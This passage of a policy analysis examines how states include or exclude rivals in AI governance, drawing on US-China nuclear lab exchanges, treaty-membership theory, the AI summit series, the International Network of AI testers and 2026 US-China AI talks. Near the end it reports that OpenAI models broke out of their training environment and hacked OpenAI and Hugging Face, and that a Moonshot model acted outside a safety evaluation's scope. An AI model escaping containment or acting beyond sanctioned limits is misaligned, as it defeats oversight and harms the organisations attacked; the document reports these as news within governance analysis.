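RAND also argues that a history of contact between American and Soviet experts made cooperation easier, while a lack of such contact hindered it with China and Pakistan. This is plausible, but the three cases are not enough to establish it. Pakistan lacked the contacts and also raised the fear about readiness, so either could explain the American decision. Contact was not enough in China's case, since by 1994 American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting one another for more than a decade, and Washington still would not let them work together on the safety of the weapons themselves.

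### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Washington did allow a programme of exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories. It ran from the mid-1990s until 1999, when a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

Hecker helped to start the programme. In October 1994 he visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, and afterwards recommended cooperation on basic science, converting defence work to civilian uses, non-proliferation and weapons safety. The State Department allowed cooperation only on non-proliferation and safeguards, which keep track of nuclear material. He writes that most people in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

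The American government also placed controls on the exchanges. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique of the committee's work published at Stanford University, describes them. A group of officials from several agencies approved every topic. Chinese visitors could not enter areas where classified work took place, except the director's office, which they visited for protocol. Counterintelligence officers checked the visitors' backgrounds, briefed American scientists before trips to China and questioned them afterwards. American delegations travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and booked their own hotels. At its peak the programme paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each of the three American laboratories.

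The largest joint project, near Beijing in the summer of 1998, demonstrated technology for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. By the end of that year, the scientists were planning to work on detecting nuclear tests by their seismic waves, which would help verify the treaty banning such tests.

The House of Representatives set up the Cox committee in 1998 to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October its investigation widened to include the weapons laboratories. An informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with a Chinese document containing details of the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. In its public report of May 1999, the committee alleged that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead in the American ballistic missile arsenal. It also said secrets had reached China through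 the exchanges between the laboratories. A Chinese government spokesman replied that China had "never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country", according to the Arms Control Association.

The evidence that China spied is stronger than the evidence that the exchanges leaked secrets. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying, including at least basic design information on the W-88. It thought China had probably used this information to inform its own designs, but was less likely to have copied American warheads directly. The panel could not determine how much China had learned from spying and how much from scientific contacts, publications or its own research. Johnston and colleagues found that the committee had offered no evidence that secrets had passed through the exchanges. Marco Di Capua, who wrote their chapter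 on the programme, handled Chinese affairs at one of the participating laboratories, so he was not a neutral judge. But none of the topics the two sides discussed came close to warhead design.

In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that the committee had listed losses without trying to weigh them against U.S. gains. The Jeremiah panel, by contrast, wanted a separate assessment of the contacts because they might have value for safety and non-proliferation.

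China withdrew first. In February 1999, a month after the committee finished its classified report, Chinese agencies told the American organisers that work on verifying the test ban would have to wait for a better time, and they cancelled further activities over the following months. Hecker recalls that Congress and US government agencies strongly discouraged contact.

The two sides tried to resume the exchanges in the 2000s. Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research, asked for a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the nuclear stockpile, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". The Chinese side resented the accusations, which had humiliated its weapons scientists at home, where many people believed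 the scientists owed their success to theft.

Cooperation with civilian institutes continued. American laboratories helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities holding radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside the city. By July 2026 only experts were still talking there, in a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states). NTI, an American non-profit that co-hosted the meeting, says rivalry between the governments has derailed official engagement.

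Washington had chosen topics with little risk of leaking sensitive information, but this also limited the benefit. A senior Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. The rest had little reason to join exchanges on that subject. Hecker is still unsure how far China's military sites adopted the better practices that its civilian institutes learned.

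He defends the exchanges, but he believes that China wanted to learn how American laboratories trained scientists and organised research more than it wanted particular secrets, and that it later rebuilt its own weapons academy along similar lines. If he is right, the controls may have guarded against the wrong kind of leak, because escorts and locked areas could not have stopped visitors from learning these things. No one could say how much China learned from the exchanges, since Chinese students and researchers were learning the same things at American universities.

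### Whether risk can be separated from development

A critic might object that governments can't discuss the risks of AI without also discussing its development, because testing a model properly requires knowing how its developer built it. If so, a government that invites a rival to discuss risk must either reveal how its models work or keep the conversation too vague to be useful.

The nuclear record partly supports this objection. Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Chinese warheads lacked "one-point safety", which means that accidentally setting off a warhead's explosive at a single point won't cause a significant nuclear explosion. This depends on the warhead's design, so American scientists could hardly have helped with it without discussing design. The academy's scientists told Hecker in October 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China carried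 out a test the week he visited. According to later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, that test was meant to demonstrate the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads, which would eventually allow China to put several on one missile. China did claim to have demonstrated a safer explosive in the last test of the series, in July 1996. The same test programme therefore served both safety and military strength, and an outsider would have struggled to tell which purpose a given test served.

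But permissive action links are a counterexample, because American officials could explain the early ones without discussing warhead design. Much of the work on AI risk can also be discussed without revealing sensitive technical details. An official who receives an incident notice can act on it without knowing how the model works. Testers can check whether a model gives false or biased answers by asking it questions, without seeing its weights. Rivals can also improve the science of testing, for example by studying how test questions that end up in a model's training data inflate its score.

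Technical safeguards can make more kinds of work safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private during an evaluation, and proposals for checking how developers use chips without needing the hardware's specifications. To guard against backdoors, rivals could develop verification software in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws in it. The researchers expect that joint tests that give a partner privileged access to a model will remain harder to protect, as will evaluations that depend on secret knowledge in fields such as cyberattack.

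The objection is therefore a good argument against dividing an agenda by subject, as the British minister Jonathan Berry did when he said Britain should discuss safety with China but share innovation only with allies. Safety includes both incident notices and the techniques that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. The objection is weaker against deciding item by item, although a government that does so has to keep revising its decisions. Bucknall and colleagues note that precautions that seemed sufficient for AI research in the early 2000s may no longer be, now that governments see the technology as a matter of national security.

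## Why small groups agree on more, and when they should admit others

Even a host with no secrets to protect may prefer to invite only a few states, because small groups of governments can often agree on stricter rules than large ones. Political scientists call this a trade-off between an agreement's depth (how much it demands of its members) and its breadth (how many states belong to it). The trade-off is difficult in AI because a state that resists strict rules may also be one of the few able to build frontier AI.

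### Five states and one rule

Suppose five states are negotiating how thoroughly developers must test frontier AI before releasing it. On a strictness scale from 0 to 10, the strictest rules they will accept are 8, 7, 6, 3 and 2. They want a single rule and every member has to consent, so the least willing member sets the level. All five can agree on a rule no stricter than 2, while the first three could go up to 6 on their own.

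A strict rule achieves little if it covers little of the technology. One simple way to compare agreements is to multiply stringency by the share of frontier AI that the members control. If the first three states hold 60 per cent, their agreement scores 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, while the agreement among all five scores 2 × 1 = 2. If the three hold only 30 per cent, their agreement scores 1.8, slightly less than the weaker agreement among all five. The two agreements score the same when the three states hold one third.

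The table gives the score for groups of every size. With equal shares, each state holds 20 per cent. With unequal shares, the first three states hold 10 per cent each, the fourth holds 40 per cent and the fifth 30 per cent.

| Members | Stringency | Score with equal shares | Score with unequal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state alone | 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| First two | 7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| First three | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
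| First four | 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| All five | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With unequal shares, the best group has four members. Admitting the fourth state halves the stringency, so it makes sense only if that state more than doubles the coverage by holding more frontier AI than the first three combined. In general, a group with stringency t and share s of frontier AI gains by admitting a state with share x if w(s + x) > ts, where w is the highest stringency the new state will accept.

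The main thing the example leaves out is that outsiders' share may grow. It treats each state's share as fixed, but testing takes time and money, which developers outside the group could spend on catching up. If the three members' share fell from 60 to 30 per cent, their agreement would score lower than the weak one. A group can try to prevent this by penalising outsiders, as the economist William Nordhaus proposed for climate policy.

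The multiplication also works only if covering half the technology brings half the safety. That may be a reasonable assumption for harms that add up, such as fraud. But it might take only one careless developer to lose control of a dangerous system, in which case the uncovered share matters much more than the score reflects.

The five limits may change. A state that would accept only 3 might accept 5 if the same rule bound its main rival, which is a reason to invite both. Other states do not have to accept an agreement just because it scores high. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, the full conference would not adopt a text that a few governments had drafted.

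### Starting small and growing

If adding members makes an agreement shallower, a group could start with its most committed members and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the best-known case for this in 1998. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven states ranked from most to least cooperative. The members vote on a single policy, and the median member's preference wins. With all eleven as members, that is the sixth state's preference, but with only the first five, it is the third state's, which is much stricter. The founders can then admit each remaining state once it is willing to adopt roughly that policy.

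In the five-state example, the first three would keep their rule at 6 and let the fourth join when it was ready to accept 6. The European Community began in a similar way. Its six founders wanted closer integration than some other western European states would accept, and including those states would presumably have weakened the treaty.

However, majority voting is a poor description of how states make agreements. A majority of the five states in the example would choose a stringency of 6, the same level the small group reached by consensus, but the two outvoted states could refuse to sign. As Gilligan points out, a district that loses a vote in a national parliament still has to obey the law, whereas no authority can force a state into a treaty.

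Admitting states in sequence also creates problems. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, distinguishes the effect of founding an organisation with many members from that of adding members later. Even if a large founding membership does not hinder cooperation, each later entrant might make further cooperation harder, particularly in a consensus-based body such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). A state that accepted a stringency of 6 to join could block a rise to 7 the following year.

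The plan also depends on the outsiders eventually wanting to join. Participants in the workshop before Bletchley feared that China would be more likely to reject principles written without it. If they were right, starting a group without China in order to write strict rules may make it harder to admit China later.

### Different obligations for different members

Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off depends on all members having to do the same thing. He compares the voting model with one in which a dominant state asks every member to contribute the same percentage of its national income to a common good. Nobody votes in the second model, but reluctant members still lower everyone's contribution because, as in the voting model, all members have the same obligation.

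His own model lets obligations differ. Each state i engages in some harmful activity, such as pollution, at a level xᵢ. It has a preferred level for itself, zᵢ, and would like every other state's level to be zero. Its utility is

Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σ xⱼ²

where the sum runs over all the other states j. A state loses when it departs from its own preferred level, and it loses from everyone else's activity. Without an agreement each state simply does what it prefers, and all of them do worse than they could by cutting back together.

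A randomly chosen state then proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a limit for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining goes to another round, possibly with a new proposer. Once all have accepted, members enforce the treaty by threatening to return to their preferred levels for a time if another member exceeds its limit.

The proposer offers each invited state just enough to make it sign and comply. If it then adds a reluctant state with a lenient limit, even a small cut by the newcomer benefits the other members. They now gain more from the treaty than they need to stay in it, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts. Gilligan proves that adding a member never loosens the limits on the other invited states, although the proposer may loosen its own limit somewhat.

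He illustrates this with four states that each prefer a level of 1 and a fifth that prefers 2.

| | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the next three states | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.465 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant state reduces total pollution by more than a third, and only part of that reduction comes from the reluctant state itself. In the AI testing example, if each of the five states tested at the strictest level it would accept, the agreement would score 5.2 with equal shares and 3.9 with unequal shares. Both scores are higher than any group's score in the earlier table.

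One reason to be careful about applying this to AI is that the model rules out free riding. The fifth state would be better off outside a four-state treaty, where it could go on polluting while the others cut back. It signs only because the model requires unanimity, so its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty for another round. Gilligan admits this is a limitation, since most real treaties can take effect without every relevant state. His result therefore gives the willing states a reason to invite the reluctant one, but doesn't show that it would accept.

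The second concerns competition. In the model, a state's preferred level of harmful activity stays the same whatever the others do. But a government that makes its AI companies test more slowly may lose ground to a rival with laxer rules and then want to relax its own. Gilligan notes that with a different utility function, states might increase their harmful activity as others reduced theirs. Accepting a lenient limit for a rival is much harder for states that are competing than for states that only share a polluted lake.

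Several large treaties do fit his argument. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main chemicals. The protocol did not require them all to emit the same amount. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, started in 1947 with 23 members and soon admitted India, then one of the most protectionist countries in the world.

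European monetary union is different because members of a currency union have to share one money supply. European governments still discussed letting a "hard core" go ahead first, and they set strict economic conditions for joining. Gilligan suggests more generally that states sometimes make an agreement in order to have the same policy, because the policy becomes more useful as more states adopt it.

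A reluctant member could have weakened the Bletchley testing plan for everyone, because shared testing methods and standards lose much of their value if each government uses its own version. The Bletchley declaration, by contrast, let approaches vary, so China's signature did not force other countries to do less, though the declaration required little of them anyway.

Gilligan models only agreements whose benefits reach outsiders, as cleaner air does. He expects the result to hold when members can keep the benefits to themselves, but he does not model that case. An agreement that makes AI safer also protects non-members, while test methods can be kept within a group. His argument therefore supports including a rival in rules on shared dangers more firmly than including it in technical collaboration.

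### Clubs of allies

The reasoning so far assumes that governments choose members for what they can contribute, but *The forces of attraction* (Davis and Pratt, 2020) finds that friendship between governments also matters a lot, even in organisations that deal with trade, aid or commodities. The paper contrasts this with theories of institutional design, including the work of Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in which states fit the membership to the problem. In those theories, a small group with similar preferences can agree and monitor compliance more easily, while a large group offers more benefits.

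Davis and Pratt examined 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. They excluded organisations that admit any state that applies, as well as regional bodies to which a state could not plausibly belong. That left 570,695 observations, each recording whether a given state belonged to a given organisation in a given year. They measured political alignment mainly by the share of an organisation's members with which the state had a formal alliance. They controlled for the state's income and type of government, its trade and history of armed disputes with the members, and other factors.

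A rise of one standard deviation in shared alliances increased the average probability of membership from 35 to 41 per cent. Having an alliance with the member that had the largest economy, compared with not having one, raised it by 12 percentage points, so the two effects are not directly comparable. Alliances predicted who founded organisations and who joined them later, but not who left. The researchers estimated that political alignment was the motive that best explained 44 per cent of decisions.

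In *Who Joins the Club?*, a summary of her book *Discriminatory Clubs*, Davis (2025) calls alignment the main predictor of membership, ahead of economic policy or the quality of government. The 44 per cent figure supports a slightly weaker claim, because it leaves a small majority of decisions to economic ties. The data are also observational, and allies tend to trade with one another, so the effect of an alliance is hard to isolate. But Davis and Pratt found a similar effect when they looked at membership after a state's alliances changed.

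They suggest that governments prefer to enrich their allies, because economic cooperation makes members richer and wealth can pay for weapons. They also suggest that governments use membership as a bargaining tool. The United States pressed other GATT members to admit Japan without making it remove substantial trade barriers, and Turkey became a founding member of the OECD although it could contribute little to economic coordination. The prospect of entry can also give members leverage over a rival. China was close to joining GATT when members suspended the talks in response to the Tiananmen massacre.

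Vague entry rules help governments favour their allies. According to Davis, most organisations let their members approve or block a candidate, and few require a standard review of its policies. Allies therefore get easier terms, while others face more conditions and delays. Discretion can also make a club too large, because members admit friendly states that are not ready for its obligations and seldom expel anyone afterwards.

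The Bletchley testing group fits this pattern, because its members did not define the "aligned interests" they wanted in future partners. However, the theory is hard to test on AI. Davis and Pratt chose economic organisations partly because political alignment is almost impossible to separate from the work itself in security bodies, and testing frontier AI has much in common with security work. The membership list would look the same whether a government kept China out of a testing session to favour its friends or because China might misuse the methods.

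Carnegie (2024), in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, reviews Davis's book and asks when a leading state should let a rival join. Membership could restrain the rival, give the two governments a channel for handling surprises, or gradually change how the rival's officials think. But it could also strengthen the rival and let it block the agenda, cheat or steal secrets. China's entry to the WTO in 2001 prompted this argument, which is still unresolved. Critics say membership made China a stronger competitor, while others think conflict with the United States would have come sooner without the trade ties.

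Carnegie also describes a compromise very close to partial participation, in which like-minded states form smaller groups inside an organisation that includes their rivals. A few WTO members did this when they prepared proposals in the "green room" and then took them to the other members. An organisation could also protect itself with confidentiality rules, penalties for disclosure or closer monitoring. These are suggestions for research, and Carnegie offers no evidence on how well they work.

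### A proposal for a two-track AI summit

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, tried to combine the advantages of small and large groups. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published their memo in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include researchers from Beijing and Shanghai and Duncan Snidal, an institutional design theorist whom Davis and Pratt discuss. According to the memo, not all of them agree with every recommendation.

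The memo recommends a core track on the governance of advanced AI and a wider track on how AI can serve the public interest. Countries could qualify for the core track based on their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts and existing or planned regulation. Members would review the criteria from time to time. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers.

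Using these criteria, the memo names 16 potential members. Eleven of them participated in the Bletchley testing statement: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other five are China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

Velasco and colleagues argue for a small core because fewer countries can reach concrete results more easily, and because states with fewer resources already have a voice in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. They note that no other forum at the time specialised in governing the most capable systems. They also warn that adding subjects such as misinformation or the future of work would draw in many more companies and complicate cooperation.

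The memo's case for including China is mostly implicit in its criteria, but it also comes up elsewhere. If the summits relied heavily on the International Network, China, as a non-member, might feel excluded and participate less, which would damage the summits' legitimacy. The memo favours neutral host countries so that all the major AI powers will attend. It also notes that trust could fall if an important participant does not belong to the organisation providing the secretariat, and gives China and the OECD as an example.

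The core would control much of the series. Its members would choose the hosts, and only they could bid to host. They would also set the agenda on advanced AI. The host would set the agenda for the wider track, and core members could propose guests for it. The memo recommends concentrating political declarations on the core track.

Under the two-track plan, unlike at Bletchley, China would belong to the smaller group and help negotiate the main texts on the dangers of AI. Thirteen countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Ukraine, would move to the wider track. The smaller group would contain no African or Latin American country, although the memo mentions geographical diversity as a factor to consider. The memo acknowledges that critics might see the plan as elitist.

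### Selecting by capability or by alignment

A forum can select members by capability, admitting states whose developers could cause serious harm, or by alignment, admitting states whose governments the members trust. The two criteria produce similar lists for AI because so many capable countries are American allies. China is the main exception, so choosing between the criteria largely means deciding whether to admit China.

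For rules about shared dangers, capability seems a better basis for admission than alignment. In the five-state example, a state with a large share of frontier AI can be worth admitting even if it lowers the common standard, and the case is stronger if it can accept a lower obligation than the others. Alignment is a poor guide to which states will accept strict rules. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, though many of their allies signed it. Davis and Pratt also found that governments sometimes admit friends who are unlikely to comply.

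According to Velasco and colleagues, AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, voluntarily committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to put safety frameworks in place, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement. A company that writes its own framework need not meet the same standard as its competitors, which probably made the commitments easier to accept but also weaker.

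Alignment matters more for technical collaboration, because the concern there is whether a partner will misuse what it learns. The two-track plan does not propose testing models with China. It treats the International Network as a separate source of technical knowledge, though it suggests that the Network find ways to cooperate with countries outside it. China could therefore be a full member of the core track and still participate only partially in AI governance as a whole.

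Selecting members by capability would not remove politics either. The memo does not say how much capability is enough, and it joins its criteria with "and/or", so a country might qualify through its regulation alone. A table in the memo mentions computing power as a possible measure, with a question mark. The existing members would decide what counts, and Davis says governments use this kind of discretion to favour their friends. A numerical threshold would leave less room for favouritism, but someone would still have to choose the number, and a country that later fell below it might be hard to remove.

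### What the summits adopted

The summits have grown since the memo appeared, without creating a formal core. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) reports that more than 100 countries took part in the New Delhi summit. The organisers emphasised development and reducing digital divides more than earlier hosts had. Even so, experts doubted whether the summit or its declaration could change the course of international AI governance.

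Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) reviewed progress in a July update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They describe growing international engagement and report that hosts have been announced up to 2028. Their original memo had recommended choosing hosts two years in advance. But the summits still depend on informal arrangements, agendas set by each host and a temporary secretariat, which they say limits the summits' long-term effect on policy. They again recommend two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and additional technical meetings.

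Even the announcement of hosts falls short of the memo's proposal. According to Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, there is no transparent way of choosing hosts. Switzerland's role as host in 2027 became certain only at the New Delhi summit, and the United Arab Emirates' announcement that it would co-host that year and host in 2028 was still unconfirmed when the group wrote. Switzerland is not among the 16 candidates for the core track, so it might not have been able to bid under the memo's rules.

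Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the UN's Geneva dialogue as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. That strengthens the argument for a smaller summit, since countries left out of it would have another place to speak. It is less clear that those countries would accept the summit's decisions, or that Washington and Beijing would agree to take part together.

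## Testing models without China and discussing risk with it

Since the Bletchley summit, governments have moved technical collaboration and risk talks to separate venues. The International Network, which does not include China, develops methods of testing AI. The United States discusses AI risks with China in bilateral talks, and Chinese experts advise on the scientific report that grew out of the summit.

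### How the International Network began

The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, which leaders adopted in May 2024, the day before China joined the ministers' session. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out that the signatories set no specific goals and said only that cooperation "may include" coordinated research, shared resources and jointly developed tests.

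The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the Network at the Seoul summit. Germany and Italy were potential members because they had signed the statement, but in September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would take the last place. Kenya was the only one of the ten members that had not belonged to the Bletchley testing group. It was also far from building frontier AI, so capability alone can't explain the list. The Americans may have wanted an African member.

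The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) set out four areas of work: studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, developing common best practices for testing it, agreeing on how to interpret the results, and sharing information and tools with countries "at all levels of development". The testing work could include joint exercises and exchanges of results from members' own evaluations. The plan for each area includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members kept the right to withhold things from one another as well as from outsiders.

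CSIS also saw an advantage for the United States, since the Network would help shape safety practices that mostly affect American companies. The Network would also give American officials regular contact with the EU AI Office, which was then preparing codes of practice for developers of the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. CSIS thought the office might draw on the Network's work if it was ready in time. A method that a few institutes agree on informally could then become part of binding law.

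### What the members do together

The members began with a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, so they could compare their methods without exposing a company's secrets. In 2025 they ran further exercises, on how models perform in different languages and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed the Network's present name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety", which Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already dropped from their own names. Britain also became the Network's coordinator.

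In February 2026 the Network published a list of points its members agreed on, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight. For example, testers should decide what a test is for before they design it, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain their results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another. None of these points is secret, and most would be familiar to any careful scientist.

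The five questions that the members left open were harder:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm
- what testers should prioritise when they lack time and money
- what information they should share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, which may include tools and other software as well as a model

Members published papers on three of these questions around the time of their next technical meeting, held in Seoul in July 2026 alongside a machine learning conference. AISI summarises them. Singapore's institute discussed how to build realistic tests of whole systems. France's institute advised testers to work out which decision a result could change, then start with quick tests to see whether longer ones are worth running. Canada's institute argued that testers should be as open as possible about their aims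 and methods, but withhold data sets on cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction and details of how to get past a model's safeguards.

The Network also completed its first best-practice guide for independent testers. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping logs, fixing common errors and elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Members plan to work on AI agents next.

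American officials have described a political purpose for this work. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said that CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST did not name China, but it is hard to see how a government could pursue that aim in a group that included China. The founding mission statement contained no such language and included a promise to engage partners in every region.

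### What China misses and what it can read

Chinese testers can download the guide, the list of agreed points and the members' papers and use them without permission, so China loses little in this respect by being excluded. Most of the Network's output so far is general advice on measurement, which its members publish because they want testers elsewhere to use it.

China misses the exchange of unpublished results. If one member's testers find that a new model can help with a cyberattack, they may tell the other members but publish only a vague summary. China also misses the informal contact through which testers learn which methods failed, because people seldom write papers about failed methods. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much China loses. The members have no duty to share sensitive findings, and the Canadian paper suggests that at least one of them is cautious about releasing such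 material.

Being outside the Network also limits China's influence over testing methods. NIST says the agreed points reflect many of CAISI's own efforts, and AISI describes the July guide as a complement to a NIST document. A country that adopts the guide therefore adopts methods to which the United States contributed heavily. China could publish a rival guide or criticise this one, but it can't object to a draft before the members agree on it. If regulators or customers come to expect tests done in the Network's way, Chinese developers selling abroad would have to follow methods that China had no part in drafting.

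China has its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents Chinese work on AI safety abroad. It is a looser body than AISI or CAISI and has no comparable government testing staff. Its structure need not have kept it out of the Network, because France joined before officially naming an AI safety institute.

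The Network's accounts of its San Diego and Seoul meetings mention researchers, companies and civil society groups, but no Chinese organisation. Individual Chinese testers may well have met the Network's testers at the academic conferences nearby, and Chinese and Western experts also talk in unofficial dialogues, but these contacts give China no part in the Network's decisions.

China's absence also limits what the Network can learn about Chinese models. Its members can test those whose weights are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's in 2025. But they have no comparable way to examine a Chinese model before release or to ask its developer why it behaved as it did.

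### The International AI Safety Report

Chinese experts have more say in the International AI Safety Report, which all the countries represented at Bletchley agreed to support. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Governments and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, while the chair and the writers decide on the final text. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

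China nominated a panel member for both editions. The United States nominated one for the first but is not represented on the 2026 panel. The Network has the opposite arrangement, with the United States as a member and China outside it. American researchers still contributed to the 2026 report, and many of the models it discusses are American.

Through the report, China helps describe the evidence on AI risks, which matters because governments are unlikely to agree on a remedy if they disagree about the danger. Panel members can challenge claims they think are weak or point out Chinese research the writers missed. However, the panel does not test models or exchange confidential results, and the report comes out only once a year, which is too slow to warn anyone of an accident.

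### American and Chinese talks before September 2026

The United States and China have tried twice to set up regular government talks on AI. The first attempt began in November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its technology. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office, but he and Xi agreed at a meeting in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

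Donald Trump revived the talks during a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, reported that he and Xi had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. It called for the two countries to cooperate on developing AI as well as governing it. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the meeting had brought AI into a more practical framework for talks. The American specialists and others consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

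Former American officials gave Chow (2026) a more self-interested reason for talking. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, they say safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could expect the same benefit, which might make each side careful about what it reveals.

By September both governments had recent accidents to discuss. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), reports that OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. Welch expected little from the Washington summit, because earlier engagement had produced mostly frustration and the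 two countries had different priorities, politics and business models. He still thought the two governments should build channels before the risks became harder to ignore.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials discussed AI at trade talks the weekend before the summit. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed there that the two governments warn each other about dangerous incidents. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The subject had passed to economic officials from the diplomats and national security officials who led the Geneva talks.

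Trump and Xi met in the Oval Office on 24 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) compares China's published account of the meeting with a social media post Trump wrote a few hours earlier. In the Chinese account, Trump told Xi that the two countries "should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". In his post, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted this too. Both could be true, since a president can favour talks and oppose new rules. But the White House had not published an account by the next morning, so for a while the only official record of what Trump had said in the meeting came from Beijing.

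According to the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which was in effect an objection to partial participation in general.

Both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the American fact sheet, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese list. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passage from each, and the two are almost identical apart from the name of the technology.

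| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| What to call AI | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

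Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. If China had agreed to the term, its officials stopped using it within a day. The disagreement has little practical effect as long as both sides mean the same technology, but it shows that the governments did not agree on even a short common text.

The incident channel is the most concrete result. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, a Chinese official might have expected a warning because developers around the world use the platform, while an American official might have seen only an attack by one private company's software on another company.

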